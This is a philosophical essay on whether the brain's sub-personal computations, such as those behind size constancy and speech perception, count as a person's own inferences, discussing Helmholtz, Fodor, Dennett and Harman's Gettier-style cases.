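# Whether a system's sub-personal computations count as its own inferences

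## Inference, computation and the difference between a person and a person's parts

Psychologists explain much of what people do without effort, such as seeing depth or following speech, by computations in the brain that people cannot observe in themselves. They often call these computations inferences. In everyday use, though, an inference is something a person makes when she comes to believe one thing on the basis of other things she believes. Philosophers disagree about whether the hidden computations are inferences in that everyday sense and, if they are, whose inferences they are.

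Judging the size of an object is about the simplest case. Call the angle that an object takes up at the eye its visual angle. Given that angle and the distance, plain geometry fixes the object's width:

size = 2 × distance × tan(half the visual angle)

An object that takes up 2 degrees of the visual field is about 3.5 cm wide if it is 1 metre away and about 10.5 cm wide if it is 3 metres away. So an egg cup nearby and a large mug across the room can cast equally wide images on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and a viewer could not tell from the angle alone which she was looking at.

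People rarely have that trouble. If someone carries the large mug from 3 metres to 1 metre, its visual angle grows from 2 degrees to about 6, but it does not seem to triple in width. Psychologists call this size constancy. Emmert's law, which the Swiss ophthalmologist Emil Emmert published in 1881, describes the role of distance. After staring at a bright patch, a person sees an afterimage, which covers a fixed area of the retina and so has a fixed visual angle. Its apparent size, however, is proportional to the distance of the surface she sees it against. An afterimage of 2 degrees should look about 3.5 cm wide against a sheet of paper at 1 metre and about 10.5 cm wide against a wall at 3 metres.

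The viewer sees the mug's size without being aware of any angle or multiplication, and she may never have heard of a tangent. Who, if anyone, inferred how wide the mug is?

A dropped stone falls as an equation describes, though nothing in the stone solves the equation, so fitting a formula does not by itself show that anyone calculated. But the formula for size needs a distance, and psychologists explain how the brain arrives at one by citing internal states that carry information. The philosopher Zoe Drayson sets out a standard explanation of this kind in *Psychology, personal and subpersonal*. The two eyes receive slightly different images. The visual system first works out which points in the two images come from the same part of the scene, for example by finding edges, where the intensity of light changes fastest. It then measures the disparity between the matching points and combines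 it with the separation of the eyes and an estimate, from the angle of gaze, of how far away the eyes are fixating. Unlike the stone's fall, this process has steps at which a mistake would give a wrong distance and, through the formula, a wrong size.

A viewer could report little that resembles the visual system's computations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observes that some levels of the visual system must use information about the eyes' rapid movements that is not available to the viewer.

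### Helmholtz's unconscious inferences

The idea that seeing involves inference is older than the computer. Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, developed it in his *Handbook of Physiological Optics*, published in full in 1867. In the central passage, translated by Lydia Patton in *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, he wrote that the mental operations that lead people to judge that a certain object is in a certain place are generally unconscious, and that "in their results" they resemble an inference. They resemble one because people directly perceive only an effect, the stimulation of their nerves, and end up with an idea of its cause.

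In 1878 Helmholtz, in *The Facts of Perception*, went further and gave the process the parts of a syllogism, an argument in which a general rule (the major premise) and a particular case (the minor premise) yield a conclusion. Many past experiences supply the rule, though nobody need ever have put it into words and the experiences themselves have long been forgotten. A new sense impression supplies the particular case. Patton illustrates this with one of Helmholtz's own examples, cast shadows. Someone who has often seen tall buildings cast long shadows at dusk sees a long shadow on the pavement and takes it for a building's. She may also see a bump on the shadow as a window. But if there is a harbour across the road, the shadow may come from a ship and the bump from a sail.

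For the mug, the rule would be something like "things that look like *this* from that distance have filled the hand when picked up." The example uses the hand because Helmholtz traced judgments of size partly to fitting the hand against the surfaces of things.

Helmholtz's rival Ewald Hering held that people are born with a visual apparatus that delivers spatial relations ready-made, without any inference by the mind. Helmholtz replied that whatever experience can override in a perception must itself come from experience. By this test, colours count as pure sensation, since nobody can talk herself out of seeing red, but most spatial perception does not, because practice can change it. He also compared perception with a native language, which an adult understands instantly without remembering the examples that taught her the words. And he noticed that beginners at drawing struggle to put down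 the shape in front of them because the object's true size keeps intruding. This fits the mug example well, since the learner can get at the conclusion, the mug's true size, much more easily than the visual angle.

I would not put much weight on the test as an argument for inference. It bears on whether spatial perception is *learned*, which looks like a separate question from whether it is an inference. A creature could learn a habit without reasoning, and an inborn mechanism might compute a size from an angle and a distance.

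Perception also differs from everyday inference in an awkward way. A person who discovers that one of her premises is false will normally give up the conclusion she drew from it, but optical illusions persist in people who know better, as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2012) points out in *Unconscious Inferences*. He describes the inferences in Helmholtz's theory as "smart bets". Helmholtz did record cases in which understanding changes what a person sees. A viewer who can make no sense of a dim scene suddenly realises what it is, and the whole image rearranges itself so firmly that she cannot get the old one back.

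Helmholtz later avoided the phrase "unconscious inference" because he wanted to keep clear of what he thought was a muddled idea that the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and his followers had attached to it. He still regarded the processes it described as the basis of all thought, but granted that they lack the certainty and refinement of scientific inference.

### Beliefs, computations and reasons

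Helmholtz claimed a similarity, but two things can have similar results and still differ in kind. Asking whether the size computation really is an inference requires definitions that do not already settle the question.

A *computation* is a rule-governed transformation of internal states that carry information. Matching edges between two retinal images and doing long division on a pocket calculator are both computations. A *propositional attitude* is a state, such as believing or wanting, whose content can be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled. Examples are the belief that the clock is slow and the hope that the meeting starts on time. An *inference* is a change of belief or intention made on the basis of other attitudes. For example, someone makes an inference when she believes that the clock is slow, sees it show five to nine and concludes that she is late.

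These definitions don't rule out that some computations are inferences. The difficulty in the mug example is that the viewer's conclusion, that the mug is large, is a belief, but its supposed premises are less clearly beliefs. She may well believe that the mug is 3 metres away, though it is hard to find a belief of hers about the disparity between her retinal images.

A *reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing something. People can have reasons that play no part in what they go on to believe, so a second term is needed. The *reason for which* someone believes or acts is the consideration on which she actually bases the belief or action, and it can differ from the reason she cites later. Suppose the viewer says that the mug is large and, when a friend asks why, answers that it is as tall as the book beside it. That is a good reason, but if she only noticed the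 book when the friend asked, it was not the reason for which she believed the mug was large, even if her answer was sincere.

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett proposed an account, in terms of information processing, of what makes a consideration a person's real reason. The conference abstract *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026) quotes his condition that the events causing what the person does must include one "with the content of my real reason". This would distinguish the book from whatever did produce the viewer's belief, but it does not settle which internal events can be her reasons at all. An event in her visual system that carries information about disparity is also among the causes of her belief, and few people would call the disparity her reason.

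### Explaining the person and explaining the brain

The same book by Dennett introduced the word "sub-personal". Dennett distinguished explanations in terms of people, with their sensations and activities, from explanations in terms of brains and events in the nervous system. In his example, a woman snatches her hand from a stove because she is in pain and knows where it hurts. According to Dennett, the vocabulary that applies to persons has nothing to add to this explanation. Any further explanation must refer to nerves and the signals they carry, and at that point, he wrote, "in a very real sense we abandon the subject matter of pains as well".

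Both kinds of explanation apply to the mug example. One is about the viewer, who opened her hand wide because she saw that the mug was large. The other is about a part of her, the visual system, which combined disparity with gaze angle. Philosophers and psychologists have since extended the word "sub-personal" to several different contrasts, which Drayson (2012) distinguishes in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*. Three of these contrasts matter for inference.

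Drayson defends the view that "sub-personal" originally described a kind of explanation. We can explain why a window broke by citing an earlier event, such as somebody throwing a stone, but to explain why glass shatters instead of bending, we cite its parts and how they are arranged, that is, its molecular structure. Everyday psychology mostly gives the first kind of explanation, tracing an action back to earlier beliefs and desires. Sub-personal psychology gives the second kind. It explains how someone manages to do something by describing her parts in psychological terms, as measuring, estimating or comparing. Used this way, "sub-personal" classifies explanations, not whether the states they cite belong to the person. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that having a belief consists in standing in a computational relation to an internal representation. If he is right, an explanation that cites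 the person and one that cites her parts can pick out the same state.

**A state that is not a belief.** Even on Fodor's view, a theory of vision needs many states that nobody would call beliefs, such as those that register where the edges are. Stephen Stich named them subdoxastic states in 1978, and many writers now call them "sub-personal states" instead. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, shows how an argument can fail by mixing this meaning of "sub-personal" with a broader one. José Bermúdez argued that Fodor's theory of thought could not explain how people evaluate their own thinking, because it is a theory about sub-personal architecture and sub-personal states are cut off from conscious evaluation and self-criticism. The first premise is true if "sub-personal" covers every state that a theory of the parts mentions, including beliefs. The second is true only of the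 states that are not beliefs, so no single meaning makes both premises true.

John McDowell, Jennifer Hornsby and others treat explanation by beliefs and desires as a special style of explanation that makes a person intelligible by showing that she did roughly what she rationally ought to do. They call a process "sub-personal" if only causal laws, and not norms of reason, apply to it, and they hold that the personal level is autonomous. In *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000), Hornsby denies that the contrast between wholes and parts could capture Dennett's point. A gas has pressure and temperature, and its molecules have motions, so there are two levels of explanation, but neither involves reasons. She therefore thinks that persons must be special in some way other than being wholes.

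Drayson replies that this view needs its own argument and cannot be derived from the distinction between two kinds of explanation. That seems right to me regardless of the history, though she may have overstated the historical case. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* finds support in Dennett's 1969 text for more than one reading. Dennett treated pain as belonging only to the personal level, as Hornsby would like, but he tied a person's reasons to events of information processing. He also split the ordinary word "aware" into two technical terms that apply to whole persons by sub-personal criteria.

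Calling the computation of the mug's size sub-personal leaves open whether it is an inference. It is sub-personal in that psychologists cite it to explain how a person sees sizes. One would still have to show whether its states are beliefs and whether norms of reason apply to it.

### Whose inference?

Perhaps the viewer made the inference. She ends up with the belief, and her not noticing any steps is a weaker objection than it seems, because people believe things they have never considered. Drayson's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of believing that oranges are not green. Gilbert Harman went further and held that much of a person's own reasoning is unconscious. But if the disparity was a premise in her inference about size, then she had some attitude towards it, and it is unclear what would make that attitude hers, since she may lack the concept of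 disparity.

Perhaps, then, her visual system made the inference. Psychologists do talk this way, and followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein object that it makes no sense to say of a brain what one can say only of a living human being. A related charge is that psychologists commit the *mereological fallacy* of applying to a part a word that is true only of the whole, like someone who concludes that water's atoms are wet because water is. Dennett answered that parts of brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that the likeness justifies stretching the words. Drayson adds that the explanation of depth perception credits parts only with tasks simpler than perceiving depth, and breaks those into simpler ones still, until only the firing of neurons remains. The explanation therefore does not need a second perceiver inside the first. It does not yet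 show that any of the simpler tasks is an *inference*, since a task can be enough like estimating to be called that without being enough like inferring.

Another possible answer is that nobody inferred anything. On this view, the computations caused a belief, and calling them "inference" is only an analogy. Fodor conceded in 1975 that such computations are not, in the most direct sense, attributable to the organism. His concession is compatible with this answer, but also with attributing the computations to the nervous system.

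Whether the inference was the viewer's own affects how we should judge her when she gets the size wrong. If it was, she reasoned badly or from a false premise, and we can ask whether she was entitled to rely on her premises. If it wasn't, she trusted her visual experience and it was inaccurate, which is a different kind of mistake and may not be a mistake in reasoning.

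## Fodor on computations that belong to the nervous system and not to the organism

Fodor made his concession near the end of an argument for something else. In the 1970s he taught philosophy and psychology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his main opponents were behaviourists, who wanted to explain what organisms do without mentioning internal states of mind. Bermúdez, in *Philosophy of Psychology*, reprints the first chapter of Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he argued against them roughly as follows. The only remotely plausible psychological models of cognition treat it as computation. A computation needs a medium, because its rules have to apply to representations of some kind. Remotely plausible theories are better than none. So, for now, psychologists should attribute a system of internal representations to organisms and try to find out what it is like.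 (Fodor's epigraph was Lyndon Johnson's "I'm the only president you've got.")

The conclusion attributes the system to *organisms*. In the last pages of the chapter, Fodor considers whether he has earned this.

### Deciding, learning and perceiving

His first model is of deciding. An agent finds herself in some situation and believes that certain actions are open to her. She computes what would probably follow from each one and ranks the consequences by preference. Her choice then depends on the probabilities and the ranking. Fodor does not say exactly how it depends on them, but one standard proposal is to multiply the value of each possible consequence by its probability and add up the results:

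expected value = (probability₁ × value₁) + (probability₂ × value₂) + …

Suppose the viewer from the mug example wants to carry the mug, now full of tea, across the room. Using one hand is quicker, but she has a 1 in 10 chance of spilling the tea. She values a quick trip without a spill at 10 and a spill at −40. Using both hands is slower, so a trip without a spill is worth only 8, but the chance of a spill is 1 in 100. The expected value of using one hand is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. The expected value of using both is 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 40, or about 7.5, so she uses both.

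The spill never happens, but it helps to explain what she did. Fodor thought behaviourists could not account for this, because they described actions as effects of the environment, and a merely possible spill is not part of anyone's environment. A computational theory can appeal to her representation of the spill, which does exist in her head.

Fodor's second case is concept learning. He does not count every change in what someone knows as learning. If people came to know Latin by swallowing blue pills, he says, they would have acquired it without learning it. Someone who learns a concept in a psychologist's experiment works out from a series of examples which property goes with the right answer, and Fodor models this as forming and testing hypotheses. The hypotheses have to be in some medium, and he thinks the medium affects how hard the task is. He cites an experiment in which Peter Wason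 and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people what amounted to tables of data and asked them to state the rule. People found "and" rules easier than "or" rules, and negating a component made a rule slightly harder. But "red and square" is logically equivalent to "not (not red or not square)", so the concept itself is neither an "and" concept nor an "or" concept. Only a representation of it can have either form, which means the difference in difficulty must come from how people represent the rule.

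Perception matters most for the question of ownership. According to Fodor, sense organs respond only to physical properties, such as the frequencies in a sound. He pictures a sensory mechanism as a function with the value 1 when the right physical property excites it and 0 otherwise. People, however, see that there is a robin on the lawn, or see by the clock that it is time for tea. To get from the physical description to descriptions like these, the perceptual system also has to use background knowledge. Any sensory input is compatible with indefinitely many descriptions of the scene, so the system must choose the best hypothesis about what is out there. Fodor calls this a kind of inference to the best explanation.

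With speech, the system computes a series of descriptions of the same noise. It starts with acoustic properties, including the formants (the frequency bands in which a speech sound has most of its energy), and goes on to speech sounds, word structure and syntax. The formants causally determine what hearers hear, but hearers have no conscious access to them. Fodor stresses that this lack of access is an empirical discovery and not a truth about knowledge in general. There are also exceptions, since phoneticians learn to notice properties of sounds that other people miss.

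### The concession

Fodor then makes two of his assumptions explicit. One is that psychologists mean their models literally, so anyone who accepts a model that attributes a state to an organism is committed to the existence of that state. He is dismissive of philosophers who accept computational models only as a manner of speaking.

The other assumption is the title's word "thought". He writes that what he has shown is "at best that there is a language of computation", since it is organisms that think. The computations in his models may well go on in organisms' nervous systems, but they are "presumably not, in the most direct sense, attributable to the organisms themselves." Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be:

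1. Thinking is something that an organism does.
2. The organism does not, in the most direct sense, do the computing that these models describe.
3. So an argument that this computing needs a medium does not yet show that *thinking* has one.

Fodor gives no argument for the second step. It is easy to accept for speech, since nobody would say that a hearer works out the formants, but harder to accept for deciding. In describing that model, Fodor himself says that the *agent* computes the probable consequences of her options, and the beliefs and preferences she starts from are surely hers if anything is. Perhaps he thought that she has the beliefs and makes the choice while her nervous system carries out most of the computation in between. He doesn't say which steps are hers and which are her nervous system's. He calls the question of what determines what a person did, as distinct from what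 her body or its parts did, "a horribly difficult problem".

Fodor also could not have meant that no computation is ever an organism's own, because he held that having a belief is itself a computational relation to a representation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* illustrates this with someone who believes that if John ran, then Mary swam, learns that John ran, and comes to believe that Mary swam. According to Fodor, she does so because of the form of the representations involved, much as a machine can apply a rule of logic by responding only to the shapes of symbols. The same event appears to be both a computation and an ordinary inference. So the concession is better read as covering only some kinds of computation, most clearly perceptual processing.

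This bears on the mug example. If some computations are a person's inferences and others aren't, the difference can't simply be that inferring is one kind of process and computing another. It has to lie in which states are involved or in how they relate to the rest of the person's mind. The closing pages of *The Language of Thought* give no account of that difference, and Fodor goes on to deny that psychologists need one.

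### What psychology can ignore

Fodor denies that this concession does psychology any harm. He agrees that philosophers should care about the difference between what a person did and what happened in her, because legal and moral responsibility can depend on it. So can phenomenology, by which he means the systematic description of conscious states. But he sees no particular reason to think that psychologists have to draw the same distinction.

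His reason comes from the aim of psychologists, which is to explain behaviour by tracing the series of transformations of information that produces it. For this purpose, Fodor says, information is "available to the organism" when the neural event that encodes it is one of the causes of the organism's behaviour. When the viewer opens her hand wide to grasp the mug, an event that encodes the disparity between her retinal images is among the causes, so the disparity is available to her. This condition is very undemanding, since she need not be able to report the disparity or use it in reasoning at large. Fodor thinks that explanations of behaviour regularly cross the boundary between the person and her nervous system, whereas Dennett had held, in Bermúdez's summary, that crossing it merely changes the subject. On Fodor's view, the categories psychologists need will include some things that organisms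 do, some that happen in their nervous systems and some that happen around them.

Fodor argues that a theory is not muddled just because it ignores the distinction between an organism's computations and its nervous system's. Every theory ignores some distinctions, so the objection would apply to all of them. He compares critics who might raise it to the Aristotelians who opposed Galileo. They thought heavenly bodies differed in kind from bodies below the Moon, and complained that Galileo's mechanics applied the same generalisations to both. Whether the same laws cover both has to be discovered, and the old classification could not settle it in advance.

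The comparison supports the point that psychologists may ignore a distinction, but in another way it works against Fodor. Galileo's successors came to think that the difference between heavenly and earthly bodies was not deep, whereas Fodor explicitly does *not* want to say this about doing and happening. He says that psychologists need not deny that the distinction exists or that people should draw it for other purposes. A better comparison would be that chemists do not distinguish stolen salt from salt that someone paid for, and nobody concludes from this that theft is unreal.

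If psychological theories don't address whether a computation is the person's own, their success isn't evidence either way. A psychologist can correctly call the size computation an inference, in the theory's sense of the word, without having shown that the viewer inferred anything. Someone who thinks, as Gilbert Harman did, that people do much of their own reasoning unconsciously needs an argument beyond the success of psychology.

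A more direct worry about the reply is that Fodor still seems to rely on the distinction between actions and happenings, which he concludes is not a psychological one and says he can do without. His definition of available information mentions *behaviour*, which he construes broadly and "intuitively" to include thinking and dreaming, but not accelerating as you fall down the stairs. His model of deciding raises the same worry. He discusses the Reverend Spooner, who was famous for swapping sounds, crying "Will nobody pat my hiccup?" Fodor explains this by assuming that Spooner meant to ask whether anyone would pick his hat up and that some mechanism scrambled the sounds. But then the psychologist is separating what Spooner intended from something that went wrong in him.

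Fodor has a partial answer. Dreaming, like falling, isn't an action, so he isn't quite drawing the everyday distinction between what people do and what happens to them. He might say that behaviour is whatever can be explained partly by events that encode information, which would include dreams and exclude falling. That would be a little circular, because he uses behaviour to say when information is available, but perhaps no more so than many useful pairs of scientific terms. The Spooner case is harder to address this way, since the intention and the scrambling are presumably both events in which the nervous system handles information. Psychologists do seem to need to know which of the two was the speaker's plan, though they may not need to make such a distinction for every state in the visual system.

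In a note, Fodor considers whether *conscious* states could be the subject of their own theory. He says they could only if some generalisations hold just for them, which depends on whether they resemble one another more than they resemble the nervous system's unconscious states. He compares them to the objects in Minnesota, which might also turn out to be a natural domain for a theory, though one shouldn't assume so. He thinks that since Freud the burden of proof has been on people who believe conscious states are special in this way.

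This note shows that Fodor's claim is empirical, as he says repeatedly. If psychologists found laws that held only for conscious states, or only for states that belong to the whole person, something like the everyday distinction would become a psychological one. His reply is therefore a prediction about how psychology would develop, and it doesn't prove that ownership could never matter to the science.

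### The little man who ties shoes

Seven years earlier, Fodor seemed willing to credit the organism itself with the knowledge behind its skills. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) imagined a little man who lives in a person's head and keeps a library. When the person wants to tie his shoes, the little man takes down the volume on shoe-tying, reads the first instruction, presses a button that makes the hand take hold of the lace, and then reads the next instruction.

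A little man who knows how to read seems to need a still smaller man inside him. Fodor replied that the instructions provide the explanation, not the little man, who is only a "representative pro tem" for whatever faculties apply information about how to tie shoes. To give a little man a job is to admit that nobody yet knows the mechanism. Fodor expected psychologists to break the instructions down into operations so elementary that a nervous system can carry them out without instructions. His later theory of a language of thought includes the same idea. The philosopher Georges Rey explains in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* that if a machine could apply the rules to the symbols of that language, no one inside needs to understand them.

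Most people can't explain how they tie their shoes, but Fodor wanted to show that they could still know it. Suppose someone can do something but can't explain how, and the best simulation of her behaviour does it by running through a certain sequence of operations. Fodor argued that she then tacitly knows the answer to the question of how to do it, and that the sequence states what she knows. Stich and Nichols describe Fodor's paper as perhaps the earliest philosophical account of this way of explaining behaviour, in which an agent is guided by knowledge she has no conscious access to.

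The knower in this test is the person, because the little man only stands in for mechanisms and the skills Fodor discusses are people's skills. Fodor also answered a regress that Gilbert Ryle had raised against the idea that skill consists in following rules. If speaking Latin well required instructions beyond those for speaking Latin, then doing *that* well would require yet more instructions, and so on without end. Fodor replied that speaking Latin well is the same activity as speaking it badly, done better.

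Fodor doesn't mention the earlier paper in the closing pages of the 1975 chapter, so he doesn't say there whether he still holds its view. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish knowing a rule from carrying out the operations. By the 1968 test, if the best simulation of the mug's viewer multiplies a distance by a tangent, then the viewer tacitly knows the formula for size. In 1975 Fodor would presumably deny that the viewer, in the most direct sense, does the multiplying. These claims are compatible, because the viewer can know a formula that only the viewer's nervous system uses.

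But the match isn't perfect, because Fodor includes what an organism knows, along with what it does, thinks and dreams, in the everyday contrasts that psychology can ignore. So when a psychologist says that someone knows a rule, we can't infer that she knows it in the everyday sense, as she might know a phone number, just as we can't infer what she does from talk of computation. Fodor can still claim that the rule is represented, that the representation guides behaviour, and that the states involved count as states of the organism for the purposes of a true psychology. The limit on what "knows" implies seems more like a qualification than a retraction, but it is a big one for anyone who read the 1968 paper as showing that people follow these rules themselves.

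### Closed input systems and open thought

Fodor's later book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) is relevant here, although it is about the design of the mind and not about whether computations belong to the organism or to its nervous system. He divided the mind into input systems, which handle perception and language, and central systems, which form beliefs and make decisions. The input systems are *modular*. The most important feature of modularity here is what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls informational encapsulation, meaning that a module can't use information in the central systems.

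Fodor's main evidence is that visual illusions persist in people who know they are illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. They still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them, apparently because her visual system has no access to her belief that they are equal.

In 1975, Fodor had written that perception depends on "such background knowledge as the organism brings to the task." On his later view, a module has only its own stock of information, which may be quite rich but is not what the person believes. The central systems are not limited in this way. When someone is deciding what to believe, any of her other beliefs could turn out to be relevant, including beliefs about an apparently unconnected subject.

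Fodor's division between closed and open systems gave psychology a distinction close to the everyday one. The processes that seem least like a person's own inferences are mostly in the closed systems, while those that seem most like her own are in the open ones. Stich had already proposed in 1978 that beliefs differ from other information-carrying states partly in how widely they combine with the rest of what a person believes, and Fodor's division makes that idea part of a theory of how the mind is designed.

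It also suggests a different way to divide up the mug example. The module computes an apparent size, and the viewer's central systems accept this appearance as accurate, which they would not do with the Müller-Lyer lines once she had measured them. Perhaps her visual system worked out how big the mug looks, and *she* inferred only that it is as big as it looks, if she inferred anything.

The two lines still need not coincide. Fodor did not say that central processes are conscious, and someone can form a belief without noticing, so she might not recognise a central process as her own reasoning. Being closed off rules a process out as inference only if one has already decided that inferences must be open to all of a thinker's beliefs. Fodor himself continued to describe the work of modules as inferential.

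The division had a drawback. In a note to the 1975 chapter, Fodor had granted that belief might be sensitive to "global" considerations, such as how simple or plausible a whole theory is, but he said the book's working assumption was that computational accounts would not break down there. By 1983 he was much less confident. According to Rey, he came to combine his theory of modules with doubt that a computational theory could explain central cognition at all. So he had been reluctant to attribute to the organism the computations that psychologists understood best, and he thought they might never find a computational explanation for the reasoning that most people would call the organism's own.

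### The program that brings its queen out early

The problem so far has been internal states that don't seem to belong to the organism. Dennett raised the converse problem in *A Cure for the Common Code?*, his review of Fodor's book. He recalled a chess program's designer criticising a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that program's queen around the board. But nothing in the program's many levels of explicit representation meant "I should get my queen out early."

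A chess program might score each position partly by counting the moves available to its pieces. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares. From h5, it could move to 13. No other piece can gain as many available moves from a single move at that stage, so a program that gave enough weight to this count would tend to bring its queen out, even if its programmers hadn't thought about queens when writing it.

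Dennett argued that attitudes like this one may be real enough features of the whole system, and useful for predicting it, without corresponding to any particular state inside it. He expected people's beliefs to be no more directly related to the processes in their brains.

This challenges Fodor's account of available information, which requires some event to encode the information and help cause the behaviour. Nothing in the chess program encodes the advice about queens, so on that account the advice is not available to the program. Yet the designer could say, informatively, that the program believes it. If human beliefs are often like this, psychologists who track only encoded information will miss some of what people believe, not just a distinction that matters to lawyers.

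Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987), where he defended the view that beliefs and desires are, in the words of Dennett's *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states." He distinguished between the rules a computer follows and the data it applies them to. The data have to be represented, but the rules need not be, since a machine can be built to behave in accordance with them. If the program never consults the advice about queens as it runs, it never has that thought, and a theory of thoughts has nothing to explain.

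This seems right about the program's *thinking*, if thinking is a series of events. It is less satisfying about belief, because people believe many things they are not thinking about and some they have never thought about. Fodor can treat the designer's remark as a loose description of how the program plays. But he then needs a way to tell which everyday remarks about people are loose in the same way, and those remarks were supposed to be his evidence that beliefs exist. He did not think psychology had to keep the everyday category exactly as it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his later comment that the conditions for counting beliefs as the same or different are "so vague and pragmatic" that they may not suit an empirical science.

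For *inference* the example is more favourable to Fodor. Suppose someone explains a move by saying that the program thought it should get its queen out early, saw a free square and concluded that it should move the queen there. The imagined program only compared the scores of positions, and the supposed premise about the queen was never among the things it compared. Attributing that belief to the program lets us predict its play but doesn't give its reason for any move. So even someone who agrees with Dennett that the whole program has the belief should hesitate to say that it inferred anything from it.

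## Harman on reasoning without awareness

We can't find out whether people reason unconsciously by asking them. The success of computational psychology doesn't settle the question either, because a psychologist can describe a computation without saying whose it is. In *Thought*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1973) instead used judgements about knowledge as his data, since he thought it easier to tell whether someone *knows* something than whether she has reasoned. He asked what reasoning people would have to be doing for those judgements to be correct.

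Harman also needed a view of the mind that allows reasoning to go unnoticed. He held a version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its role in a larger system. On this view, the person looking at the mug believes that it is large if she is in a state that looking at large mugs tends to produce and that leads her to open her hand wide, say "it's large" and look for a deep shelf. Reasoning is a process in which such states change one another, and it can occur without her noticing. But a functionalist could insist that a belief's role includes being available for report. Functionalism therefore allows for unconscious reasoning but doesn't show that it happens, so Harman needed the argument from knowledge to show that.

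### Working back from knowledge

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief without having knowledge. Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, discusses a well-known case of this. Mary's friend Mr Nogot tells her that he owns a Ford, shows her the ownership certificate and reminds her that she saw him drive up in one. She concludes that Nogot owns a Ford, and from this that one of her friends owns a Ford. Unknown to her, someone has just repossessed Nogot's car. Another friend, Mr Havit, happens to own a Ford, but Mary has no reason to think so. Her belief that one of her friends owns a Ford is therefore true and justified, but she doesn't know that one of them does.

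If Nogot had still owned the car, Mary could have known the same conclusion from the same evidence. The natural explanation of the difference is that she inferred it from another conclusion, about Nogot, which is false in the original case but would be true if he still owned the car. Harman draws a general principle from this: "Reasoning that essentially involves false conclusions, intermediate or final, cannot give one knowledge."

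The principle applies only when reasoning essentially involves a false step. Suppose people could accept anything that their evidence makes more than 99% probable. Say that Mary's evidence makes it 99.5% probable that Nogot owns a Ford, and that if he doesn't, there is a 30% chance that another of her friends does. Then the probability that one of her friends owns a Ford is 0.995 + 0.005 × 0.3, or 99.65%. She could accept that conclusion directly from her evidence, all of which is true, without first concluding that Nogot owns a Ford. Her reasoning would contain no essential false step, so the principle could not explain why she lacks knowledge.

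A defender of the 99% rule might reply that Mary lacks knowledge because she could have drawn a false conclusion from her evidence, whether or not she needed that conclusion. Harman answers that everyone can infer some such falsehood, so by this standard nobody would know anything. For example, if Mary hasn't heard the result of a lottery, her evidence makes it extremely probable that any given ticket lost, including the one that won.

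It doesn't help to count only those falsehoods whose denial would block the inference. Any conclusion *h* with a probability of 99.5% can be joined to the false claim *r* that the winning ticket, one of a million, lost. The combined claim "*h* and *r*" is false but still highly probable. If Mary assumed it was false, the probability of *h* would drop to about 1 in 5,000, because she is far more likely to be wrong about *h* than about one ticket in a million. Denying the combined claim would therefore block the inference to *h*, even when *h* has nothing to do with lotteries.

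Harman concludes that the 99% rule is at fault, not the principle about false steps. This bears on whether reasoning is something people themselves do, because whether Mary knows depends on the steps she actually took as well as on how strongly her evidence supports her belief. Her reasoning is therefore a process in her with particular steps, and a judgement that she lacks knowledge can be evidence of what those steps were.

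Mary, though, would say that Nogot owns a Ford if anyone asked her, so the crucial step in her case isn't hidden. To support the claim that people reason *unconsciously*, the method has to uncover steps that they would not mention.

### Conclusions that explain the evidence

Harman's account of what justifies a conclusion, if high probability does not, adapts a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1967. Goldman held that someone knows a fact only if it has the right causal connection to her belief. Harman made the connection part of what people infer. In his theory, each step of inductive reasoning has a conclusion of the form "Y because X", from which the thinker can deduce X or Y. She should accept the best of the competing explanatory statements. He preferred "because" to "causes" since the fact that all emeralds are green doesn't cause a particular emerald to be green,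 although it can explain why that emerald is green.

On this theory Mary infers, among other things, that Nogot owns a Ford now because he owned one before, and there she goes wrong.

Other cases involve steps that people are less likely to notice. Someone strikes a match of a brand that has always lit for him. This match is defective and needs a higher temperature than striking can produce, but a burst of radiation from the sun happens to ignite it at that moment. His belief that the match would light was true and well supported, but it wasn't knowledge. Harman explains this by saying that the man had inferred, falsely, that the match would light *because* matches of this brand generally do when struck. Few people consciously think this when they strike a match.

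The story of Omar involves an even less noticeable step. Omar falls down drunk in the street and dies of an unrelated heart attack, and a fiend later cuts off his head. You walk by, see the headless body and come to know that Omar is dead, although decapitation didn't kill him. Harman suggests that you rely on a generalisation about people without heads and rule out rival statements that would explain how Omar could still be alive, such as that doctors have connected his head to his body with tubes. If doctors had done so in an experiment that failed, you would be right that he was dead but would not know it. So your reasoning apparently included the conclusion that there were no tubes, which had surely not crossed your mind.

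The same approach covers statistics. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or weighted to land heads 60% of the time, and it lands heads 4,983 times in 10,000 tosses. Even a fair coin has less than a 1 in 100 chance of producing exactly that number, yet you can learn from the result that the coin is fair. Fairness is the better explanation because it makes the result more than 10⁹¹ times as probable as the weighting does. But suppose the coin is fair and the person tossing it can make it land either way, and deliberately arranged a roughly even split. You are right that the coin is fair and your evidence is the same, but you don't know that it is fair. In Harman's view, this is because your reasoning included the false explanation that the result came from random tosses.

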